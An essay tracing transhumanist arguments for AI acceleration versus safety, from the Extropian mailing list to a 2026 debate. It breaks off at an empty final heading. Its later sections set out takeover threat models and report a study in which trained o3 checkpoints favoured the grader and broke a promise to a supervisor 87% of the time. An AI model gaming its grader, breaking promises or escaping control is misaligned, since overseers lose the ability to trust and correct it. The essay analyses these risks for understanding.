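# Should transhumanists champion AI safety or AI acceleration?

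## How one movement came to hold two views of AI

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome aging, disease and other limits of human biology. Transhumanists want far longer lives and better minds. Some want to leave biology behind through whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a particular person's brain. Medicine is far from achieving any of this, so many transhumanists look to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can. They expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and they hope it will do research that might take human scientists centuries.

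Advanced AI might kill everyone. Some transhumanists nevertheless favor acceleration, meaning that developers should build it fast, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow them down. Others put safety first and want developers to hold advanced AI back until they can show it is safe enough. Much of the disagreement is about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Few people on either side want superintelligence never to be built, so they mostly disagree about when and under what conditions to build it.

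### The Extropians and their offshoots

Both positions developed on one mailing list. In the late 1980s the philosopher Max More founded Extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism. A 1995 article in the Ottawa Citizen described it as a mix of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, science fiction, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later).

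More's Extropy Institute ran the extropians mailing list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a post introducing a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a self-taught teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many were waiting for the Singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized the word. His essay *Technological Singularity* described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future."

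Yudkowsky admired the Extropians' mailing list but thought it led to too little action. In April 1999 he announced a spin-off list in a message with the subject line *LIST: Singularitarians*. He wrote that people had complained that the Extropians seldom discussed what to do now, and that those talking lacked the resources to do anything. The new list was for bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible, and he would relax its entry standards for millionaires. Its rules excluded discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss those topics could go back to the Extropians' list.

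A second offshoot, SL4, started in February 2000. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four," the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how much strange future technology a person can take in calmly. One early member, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers long arguments there about the excluded question of whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky insisting it would be dangerous. The split was friendly enough that SL4 held its chats on the Extropy Institute's server, for which Yudkowsky thanked his hosts in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. The institute closed in 2006, when its board judged its mission "essentially completed," according to the entry on Extropianism at doc.surf. The mailing list continued on a new platform.

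### Yudkowsky's reversal

The man who argued on SL4 that AGI was dangerous had spent the previous years trying to build it as quickly as he could. He criticized his earlier views in a series of 2008 blog posts, which the website Read the Sequences now hosts. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he describes reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at age nine and learning to divide people into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and those who had fought vaccines and steam engines. When someone remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed a call for a ban would follow.

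In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next. In *Sites*, a post to the Extropians list that November, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity." It included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's opening lines, which describe computers that double in speed every two years and what happens when AIs do the research. If each doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time, then once the researchers are computers that have just doubled in speed, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed is, in theory, unlimited.

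He assumed the result would be good. When people told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that his own ethics rested on his intelligence, so he reasoned that superintelligence had to bring "supermorality" with it.

By 1997, Eliezer Yudkowsky had what he considered a proof that humans should build a superintelligence. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that either some outcomes are better than others or none are. If none are, every choice has the same value, so that possibility can be ignored when comparing choices, however probable it is. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since humans have failed for millennia to agree on what the meaning is, they should build something smart enough to find out. If a critic objected that the superintelligence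 might wipe out humanity, he would have answered that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the critic had no grounds for objecting.

Yudkowsky had also found another reason to hurry. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts claim that it would be easy to defend against molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He thought this absurd, and while arguing about it he noticed for the first time that humanity could die out. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted on January 1, 2000, proposed building a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, or preferably 2005, before a nanotechnological war could break out. He called for open-source code, an industry to develop it and a nonprofit to coordinate the effort. He wanted supporters to be prepared to fight regulation of AI or evade it, if necessary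 by moving the project to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the nonprofit that July as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013. The plan was meant to hasten the Singularity, but the institute's official purpose already specified that the AI should be "Friendly." The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the Timelines wiki, quotes the purpose from the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." By "Friendly," Yudkowsky meant designed to remain benevolent as it improves itself.

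In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recounts that the idea began in 2000 with concern for his donor. Even if nothing is objectively right, he thought, some people would still prefer that an AI not kill them, and Brian Atkins, who was funding the work, was presumably one of them. This damaged his proof more than he saw at the time, because the proof had canceled out the case in which nothing is right, and that case still included people who wanted to live. He began designing a fallback morality for them, and so had to think for the first time about how anyone would write a morality into a program.

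Very little else changed at first. He admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2001 Friendly AI was a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless," and that he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

A science fiction story he was trying to write finally moved him. It involved a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to happen with no mind behind it, and he asked what this effect had in common with human intelligence and natural selection. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he answered that all three are optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An intelligent machine of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes. However good the model is, the ranking need not favor human welfare, and the same machine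 with a different ranking would pursue other outcomes just as skillfully. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity and filled the reachable universe with computers that had no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates this to late 2002. He decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build the AI. He now thought that his arguments for pressing ahead might be clever but did nothing to reduce the danger.

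Yudkowsky gave this account at least six years afterward, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Documents from the time support his description of where he started, but they suggest that his views changed less suddenly than he describes. Friendliness was part of the institute's stated purpose well before the break, and he published a long technical treatment, "Creating Friendly AI," in 2001. In 2002 he began to treat friendliness as a condition he had to meet before starting, rather than a precaution he would take along the way. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

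Yudkowsky kept more of his old outlook than that disclaimer implies. In 2008 he still thought the technophiles had been right about most regulation, and he cited an estimate that slow American drug approval causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 casualties a year and prevents about 5,000. But he made an exception for AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about his own folly. He argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and its work would not matter. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would never see what the problem required until they stopped watching their rivals.

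### Bostrom's path to 2023

Nick Bostrom, who had no such conversion, founded the World Transhumanist Association (later renamed Humanity+) with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998. They wanted a broader and more academic transhumanism than the Extropians' libertarian one. In 2002 Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. His list included a badly programmed superintelligence, such as one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

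The second half of that definition counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so it also covers a civilization that survives but never develops the technology to become anything more. Bostrom's 2002 list included this outcome under the heading of technological arrest. His transhumanism and his fear of AI both came from the premise that permanently losing humanity's potential would be a catastrophe.

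Bostrom's fear of AI got most of the attention. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on how a superintelligent machine might arise and why it would be hard to control, took the subject from mailing lists to a wide public. So when he told the magazine UnHerd in 2023 that fear of AI might go too far, enthusiasts for rapid development welcomed him as a convert. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the interview with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist," a reference to what the investor Peter Thiel had called him.

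*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the passage at length, shows a smaller shift. Bostrom said it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost," in which stigma leads to a permanent ban and humanity then dies of something else, perhaps synthetic biology. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than he had a year earlier. He also said he regretted focusing so much on risk, but that the world should still be somewhat more worried than it was. About four fifths of the interview concerned the dangers of AI.

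Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, disagreed with Bostrom about the odds, because he thought underreaction was far more likely. But he valued the technology at least as highly as Bostrom did, which is surprising if you think the safety camp opposes AI. He said MIRI's leaders thought that never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value.

### The same people in January 2026

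On January 9, 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list debated the future of AI online: More, the designer and theorist Natasha Vita-More, the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg, and Yudkowsky. Humanity+ released the video later that month. The AGI developer Peter Voss introduced it, and short commentaries preceded the debate, including Vita-More's interview with Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies. Max More argued for going ahead, saying that aging will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Mindplex Magazine's *An extropian festival* (2026) portrays the other participants as stressing the danger of not building AI, which leaves Yudkowsky alone on his side. Its reviewer openly identifies with the "hardline pro-AI camp," and this grouping oversimplifies the position of Sandberg, who worked for years on catastrophic risks at Bostrom's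 institute in Oxford and favors something between racing to build AI and banning it.

The best-known illustration of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, which destroys humanity to turn its atoms into paperclips. Bostrom made it famous, but Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said they might have thought of it first. Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and were still not aligned.

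### The charge that both camps are one ideology

Some critics see the dispute over AI as a disagreement within a single movement. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, made this case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a program of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's writings. Effective altruism tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and longtermism gives great moral weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies form a single bundle that descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build AGI.

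As evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics, they point to Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterward became president of the British Eugenics Society. They also find eugenic concerns in later work. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that less intelligent people will have more children, although he expected other technologies to make this irrelevant. In 1996 he had sent the Extropians mailing list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologized for the email in 2023.

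The rest of their evidence concerns people and money, and the history of the Singularity Institute supports it. Thiel matched donations to the institute in 2006 and was later an early investor in DeepMind. Ben Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto and wants AGI soon, was once the institute's director of research.

James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s, had answered an earlier version of the critique in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. They compared the critique to a conspiracy theory because it treats association as proof of a common purpose, and they objected that it leaves out left-wing futurism. That tradition existed by the 1920s, when the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal were imagining the redesign of the human body. Pointing to it is a weaker answer on eugenics, which many people on the left supported in those years.

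David Wood, a British futurist and former smartphone executive, offered himself as a counterexample in *Against Contractionism*, a reply in Mindplex Magazine to an interview with Torres. He calls himself a transhumanist and a singularitarian but rejects longtermism. He cares about the welfare of people alive today, and he doubts that talk of trillions of future people guides many decisions in Silicon Valley. He also opposes accelerationism, and wants society to slow down at some times, speed up at others and steer throughout. One person's views cannot refute a claim about where an industry's ideas and money came from, but they are a reason not to infer what someone thinks about AI from any one letter of the acronym.

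Among the founders, More and Yudkowsky shared a mailing list and much the same hopes, but they reached opposite conclusions about how fast AI should be developed because they disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to kill people. The movement's ancestry is not evidence about that risk. The charge of eugenics has more force against their shared goal of improving human beings, since any such program has to say which traits count as improvements and who decides. Transhumanists answer that each person should decide for themselves, whereas the eugenicists relied on the state to sterilize people against their will. Gebru and Torres do not think free choice removes the problem, because the choices would still rank some kinds of people above others.

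They advise engineers to give up on AGI and build systems with a defined purpose that someone can test. In practice, their position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to More's, though they regard Yudkowsky's talk of extinction as part of the ideology and a distraction from the harm AI companies already do.

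## The case for acceleration

Most transhumanists who want AGI soon grant that it could kill everyone, but they doubt that anyone has shown this to be likely, and they think that holding AGI back would also do harm. Some also argue that nobody can stop technological growth, or that growth is good in itself.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems and was then chairman of Humanity+, wrote an essay doubting what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He was replying to readers who had filled the comments under a post about his project at the time with warnings that he might kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being sure of safety to committing the Holocaust. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET)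 also published the essay.

Goertzel agreed with the institute on much, including that AGI is an existential risk. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), his exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, begins with their agreement that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it.

Goertzel could not find a careful argument for the Scary Idea in print, so he reconstructed it as follows: A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human value is complex and fragile, so even an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into disregarding ours. Once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably go through a hard takeoff, jumping from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months, and people will have little hope of stopping it. Unless its makers have first proved the design Friendly,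 the resulting AI will probably not respect anyone's right to exist. Goertzel thought this argument made sense if you accept its premises, but he didn't accept them.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some empathy with it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel's reply, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, makes a better objection, that developers won't pick a mind at random. They will start their AGIs off with some version of human values and put them to work for at least some people. That is a fair answer to the premise as Goertzel stated it, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need that premise. They argue that developers who grow an AI by training it don't get to choose the goals it ends up with.

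Goertzel addressed the fragility of human values by pointing out that they have changed over the centuries, take many forms today and will keep changing alongside AGI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since everyone who has held those values had a human brain and human needs. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

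Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the odds that an AGI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven so, would still treat people well after a takeoff. So his essay shows only that nobody knows how high the risk is, which you could take as a reason to wait. He favored going ahead because other dangerous technologies were coming anyway and unaided human minds might not cope with them. AGI could help with that, and could also cure the diseases that were killing people in the meantime.

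Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Mathematical proofs apply to idealized computers, but real computers obey physical laws that scientists may have to revise. Nobody knows how to state "friendliness" as a goal precise enough to use in a proof. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He suspected that any general intelligence with realistic resources has to be somewhat unpredictable.

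Goertzel's alternative was to learn from early systems. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work toward a theory that fits both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as going on to superintelligence, building an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology, or pausing. Goertzel was therefore open to a pause, as long as evidence from real systems came first. Companies have since released many early systems, and researchers study them closely. But humanity hasn't made the collective decision, and the plan included nothing to make competing developers wait for it.

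### Intelligence, kindness and open development

In his 2025 reply, Goertzel also disputes the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He accepts it in theory, but says that in practice mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion further than other mammals do. He adds that developers can already shape the behavior of large language models by training, which suggests that AIs can learn values. The comparison between animals is open to question because octopuses are also clever, yet they raise no young and sometimes eat each other. Mammals' compassion may come from nursing their young rather than from intelligence.

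David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom, doubts that a superintelligence would be a paperclip maximizer. His 2012 essay "The Biointelligence Explosion" distinguishes narrow cleverness from "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which would understand what other beings feel as well as it understands physics, and so would not want to turn them into paperclips. He also argues that digital computers cannot be conscious because they cannot bind separate pieces of information into a single experience. But a chess program can win without feeling anything, and a more capable AI may not need sentience either. If Pearce is right about digital computers, a digital AI that could outplan and outbuild humanity would lack the empathy he expects to restrain it.

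Goertzel puts more weight on who controls AGI. He wants thousands or millions of people to develop and govern it in the open, on decentralized platforms such as his own SingularityNET, so that no company or army can build its narrow goals into it. He compares this to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software because more people inspect it. He fears that talk of doom will put a small elite in control or drive the work underground, to the least scrupulous developers. In a 2015 review essay that shares the main title *Superintelligence* with Bostrom's book, he interpreted Bostrom as willing to restrict the research to a few government-approved scientists.

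In his 2010 essay, Goertzel wrote that he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. That is a problem for this plan, because open development would give those people early AGIs too. If a faulty program becomes a weapon, publishing a correction does not disarm the people who already have a copy.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagree less about today's technology than the titles of their works suggest. The claim in Yudkowsky's book is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, as one reader pointed out under Goertzel's post. Goertzel thinks large language models lack the architecture for human-level AGI. He is building a different system, Hyperon, which he hopes will be capable of reflection and moral judgment. He says this makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee one.

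### Hanson, and how fast a takeoff could be

Robin Hanson made the economic argument against a hard takeoff in a long debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights into intelligence, let its AI improve itself, and soon be more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements, which leak to competitors or get sold, so the whole economy grows together. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team invented much of modern computing but did not get far ahead of everyone else.

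Hanson thought growth could speed up sharply. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Another shift of that size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he objected to the idea that one machine would cause the shift alone. Yudkowsky answered that the history of human innovation was a poor guide, since people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

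In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on eleven weeks of research inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The public also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment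 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If the pace doubled and then held steady, each piece of work that used to take two years would take one. This would not be a hard takeoff, because in a hard takeoff the pace keeps rising. In Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, for example, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. An AI's capability depends on both computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and has kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computers for experiments, so adding only labor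 brings diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so after rounding for uncertainty, a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times the labor. Because researchers make the easy discoveries first, keeping up the new pace takes more, perhaps ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

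Hanson could find some support in this, because it means that ten times the labor yields only twice the progress. But a company can add AI labor far faster than it can hire people. Cotra writes that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

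Anthropic's redactions are also some evidence against Hanson's claim that innovations leak. The company said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes it knows things they don't. But this falls far short of showing that a single project could outgrow the world economy.

Hanson has since added an argument that does not depend on speed. In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, he treats AIs as humanity's descendants, made by people and formed by human culture. He argues that every generation gives way to successors whose values would have disturbed it, and he sees no good reason to hold AIs to a stricter standard because they are machines. Some transhumanists talk the same way about their "mind children." But the argument offers little comfort to people who joined the movement because they did not want to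 give way to a next generation. Human children also usually let their parents live out their lives, and the dispute is over whether AIs would do the same.

### Max More's case against restriction

More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology. He meant it to rival the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. He wants them to count the benefits lost through a restriction as well as the harm it prevents, to rely on evidence rather than public fear, and to match any measure to the size and probability of the danger. Under his principle, people are free to innovate by default, so whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it.

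The principle is meant to correct a real bias. When a new drug kills someone, there is a victim and somebody to blame, but when a regulator delays a good drug, the people who die waiting seldom know that it could have saved them. In applying this argument to AI, More counts the deaths from aging that AI might prevent.

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. More called this "a terrible idea." He thought China and Russia would ignore a pause, and noted that many earlier predictions of catastrophe had failed. His essay that year, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity," compared the possible gains from superintelligence with the dangers. It also listed eight conditions, from the essayist Rohit Krishnan, that must all hold for AI to destroy humanity: the AI must have real intelligence, pursue goals, be able to act in the world, escape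 control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people.

Multiplying eight probabilities easily gives a small number. If each condition has a 50% chance, the product is about 0.4%. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that the eight conditions describe only one route to disaster. An AI might also have a design flaw, be hacked, meet conditions its makers never expected, or interact badly with other AIs, and the risks from separate routes add up. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total risk of almost 10%.

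Both calculations are valid, but multiplication applies to the steps within one route to disaster, and addition applies across routes. Wood himself expects disaster to come from several things going wrong together. Even for a single route, the product depends on the probability given to each condition. At 90% each, it is 43%, a hundred times the earlier figure. The conditions also depend on one another, since an AI that improves itself and deceives people is much more likely to escape control. "Unique" does not seem necessary, because several AIs could do the damage.

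More replied in a comment under Wood's post that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and had ended up listing his obstacles to disaster without doing so. He agreed that adding makes sense across the full range of AI risks, but he still thought multiplying was mostly right for the specific doom scenario in his essay.

He conceded less on regulation. Wood had accused him of offering only two choices, stopping in fear or rushing ahead, and had argued that a traveler facing a dangerous river could also look for a place to build a bridge. More pointed out that his essay proposed a range of measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He would hold the makers and users of AI liable for the harm they cause, through product recalls, the common law, contracts and insurance. But he opposed a central department of AI, which he expected the industry to capture,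 and he cited America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic case of harmful regulation.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage takes more care. But a court can take no more from a company than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Wood would let people make mistakes and learn from them where the harm is local, but wants a stricter approach where the result could be global ruin. Insurance could provide part of that stricter approach if the law required it and insurers refused to cover the most dangerous projects, though insurers would then be deciding in advance what is safe enough, much as a regulator does.

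In the January 2026 debate, Natasha Vita-More remarked that even old friends are not aligned, which implies that nobody should expect more of a machine. The reviewer for Mindplex Magazine went further and called misalignment one of the engines of progress. But people live with disagreement partly because nobody is strong enough to overpower everyone else, and because even enemies need the same air and food. A superintelligence might be that strong, and it might not need air or food.

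Yudkowsky's opponents in that debate also favored a "Swiss cheese" approach to safety, layering several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Airlines and hospitals use this approach. It works when failures are accidents and rarely coincide, but it gives less protection against an intelligent opponent looking for a way through every layer.

### Growth as destiny

Ray Kurzweil's case for AI is mostly a forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated from the exponential improvement of computers to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects people to merge with their machines, conquer disease and stop dying of old age.

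Kurzweil takes the dangers more seriously than his reputation suggests, and both books discuss them at length. In 2005 he conceded that no purely technical safeguard would hold against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence can always get around the precautions of a lesser one. He hopes that AI will grow out of human society and into human bodies, and so carry our values with it. He would not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, arguing that those who agreed to it would fall behind those who did not. But he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a direct link between brains and computers only in the 2030s, so for some years AI would have to be safe without that link.

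Goertzel likewise wrote in 2010 that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. This may be true if it means that nobody can stop AGI for good, but that is no reason to hurry, since people can delay or redirect things they cannot prevent. More's example is even evidence against inevitability, since he complains that nuclear regulators succeeded in holding back a powerful technology.

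Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turns the forecast into a goal. Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out its principles online in 2022. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. They hold that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, that life and civilization are such arrangements, and that people should follow this tendency by building larger and more intelligent civilizations. They trust markets to do it and oppose central control of AI. (Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, a later proposal, would speed up defensive technologies in particular.)

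The physics comes from research on systems that absorb energy from outside and shed it as heat. The chemist Gavin Crooks proved that a process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as probable as the same process run backward, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why some changes are hard to undo. The theorem does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, and applying it to whole civilizations requires much more argument.

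Even if the universe favors growth, people still have to decide whether to help it along, because a claim about what tends to happen does not settle what anyone ought to do. Aging and death are also consistent with thermodynamics, and transhumanists object to both. An accelerationist can answer that pursuing growth is practical advice, since societies that refuse to grow will lose to those that do. That might be true, but it is an argument about competition, and it gives no reason to favor a winner that destroys everyone. Judged by energy use alone, the universe of idle computers that Yudkowsky's 1997 design would have produced would be a great success. Verdon and Bayeslord also want consciousness to survive and spread, but they cannot derive that goal from thermodynamics.

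E/acc's 2022 statement openly departs from transhumanism, saying that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." Max More wants AGI so that people now alive can go on living. If machines replaced those people and settled the galaxy, that could still count as a success under e/acc.

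## The case for safety first, and proposals between a race and a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want people alive today to go on living, and they expect a superintelligence built any time soon to kill those people. Even Émile Torres notes, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, that the two men do not oppose superintelligence as such. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that alignment does not look unsolvable but that humans are nowhere close to solving it.

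### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts with how companies make AI models. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct answer more likely, and repeats this billions of times. The trained model may draft legal briefs, but nobody designed its inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which people can do with water and sunlight without understanding photosynthesis.

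Training rewards a model's behavior, regardless of the goal behind it. One comparison is the human taste for sugar. Natural selection favored people who found energy-rich food, so people evolved to enjoy sweetness. Once they controlled their food supply, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise end up wanting something that only accompanied approval during training. With enough power, it could get this in ways nobody intended, such as drugging people so that they express happiness.

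Such an AI could harm people without hating them. People destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and a superintelligence might similarly take what people need to live because it wants those resources for something else. On this view, the AI would certainly win the conflict, just as you can predict that you will lose to the chess program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will make.

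The book adds that there will be no second try. When an AI is too weak to take over, its makers can see it fail and correct it. The first AI strong enough to take over will be in a situation no earlier AI faced, and if its goals are wrong, nobody will be able to fix them.

A critic can accept that training produces somewhat wrong goals and still doubt that everyone would die. Natural selection made most people love their children, even though it did not make them want as many descendants as possible. An AI that kept even a little real concern for people might leave them the Earth, since it would give up almost nothing if it could use the rest of the galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares think human welfare is too specific a goal for training to produce by luck. A distorted concern for people might also be satisfied by something very different from a good human life, much as sucralose satisfies a taste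 for sugar.

### What one training run suggests

Researchers can test the claim about goals on existing models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model that does what its developers intend and one that only tries to score well will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

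*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers took four snapshots, or checkpoints, from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while another copy learns the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the leadership's do.

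Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the leadership, the users or a fictional European law. The results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the model was not simply becoming more sensitive to authority in general.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and finishing its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

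This supports the claim that training does not reliably instill the goals developers intend. It also makes good test results less reassuring, since a model may be honest in a test because the test appears to reward honesty. But the model learned to pursue a high score, which is the most obvious thing for such training to teach, rather than a bizarre goal like the ones Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The 9% figure also means that the late checkpoint mostly kept its word when the grader appeared to reward that.

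No one tested what such a model would do if it could seize control of its own grading. The tasks were mostly short, all the o3 checkpoints came from a single run, and none had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will work on future models, which might detect planted beliefs.

### A treaty, and smarter people

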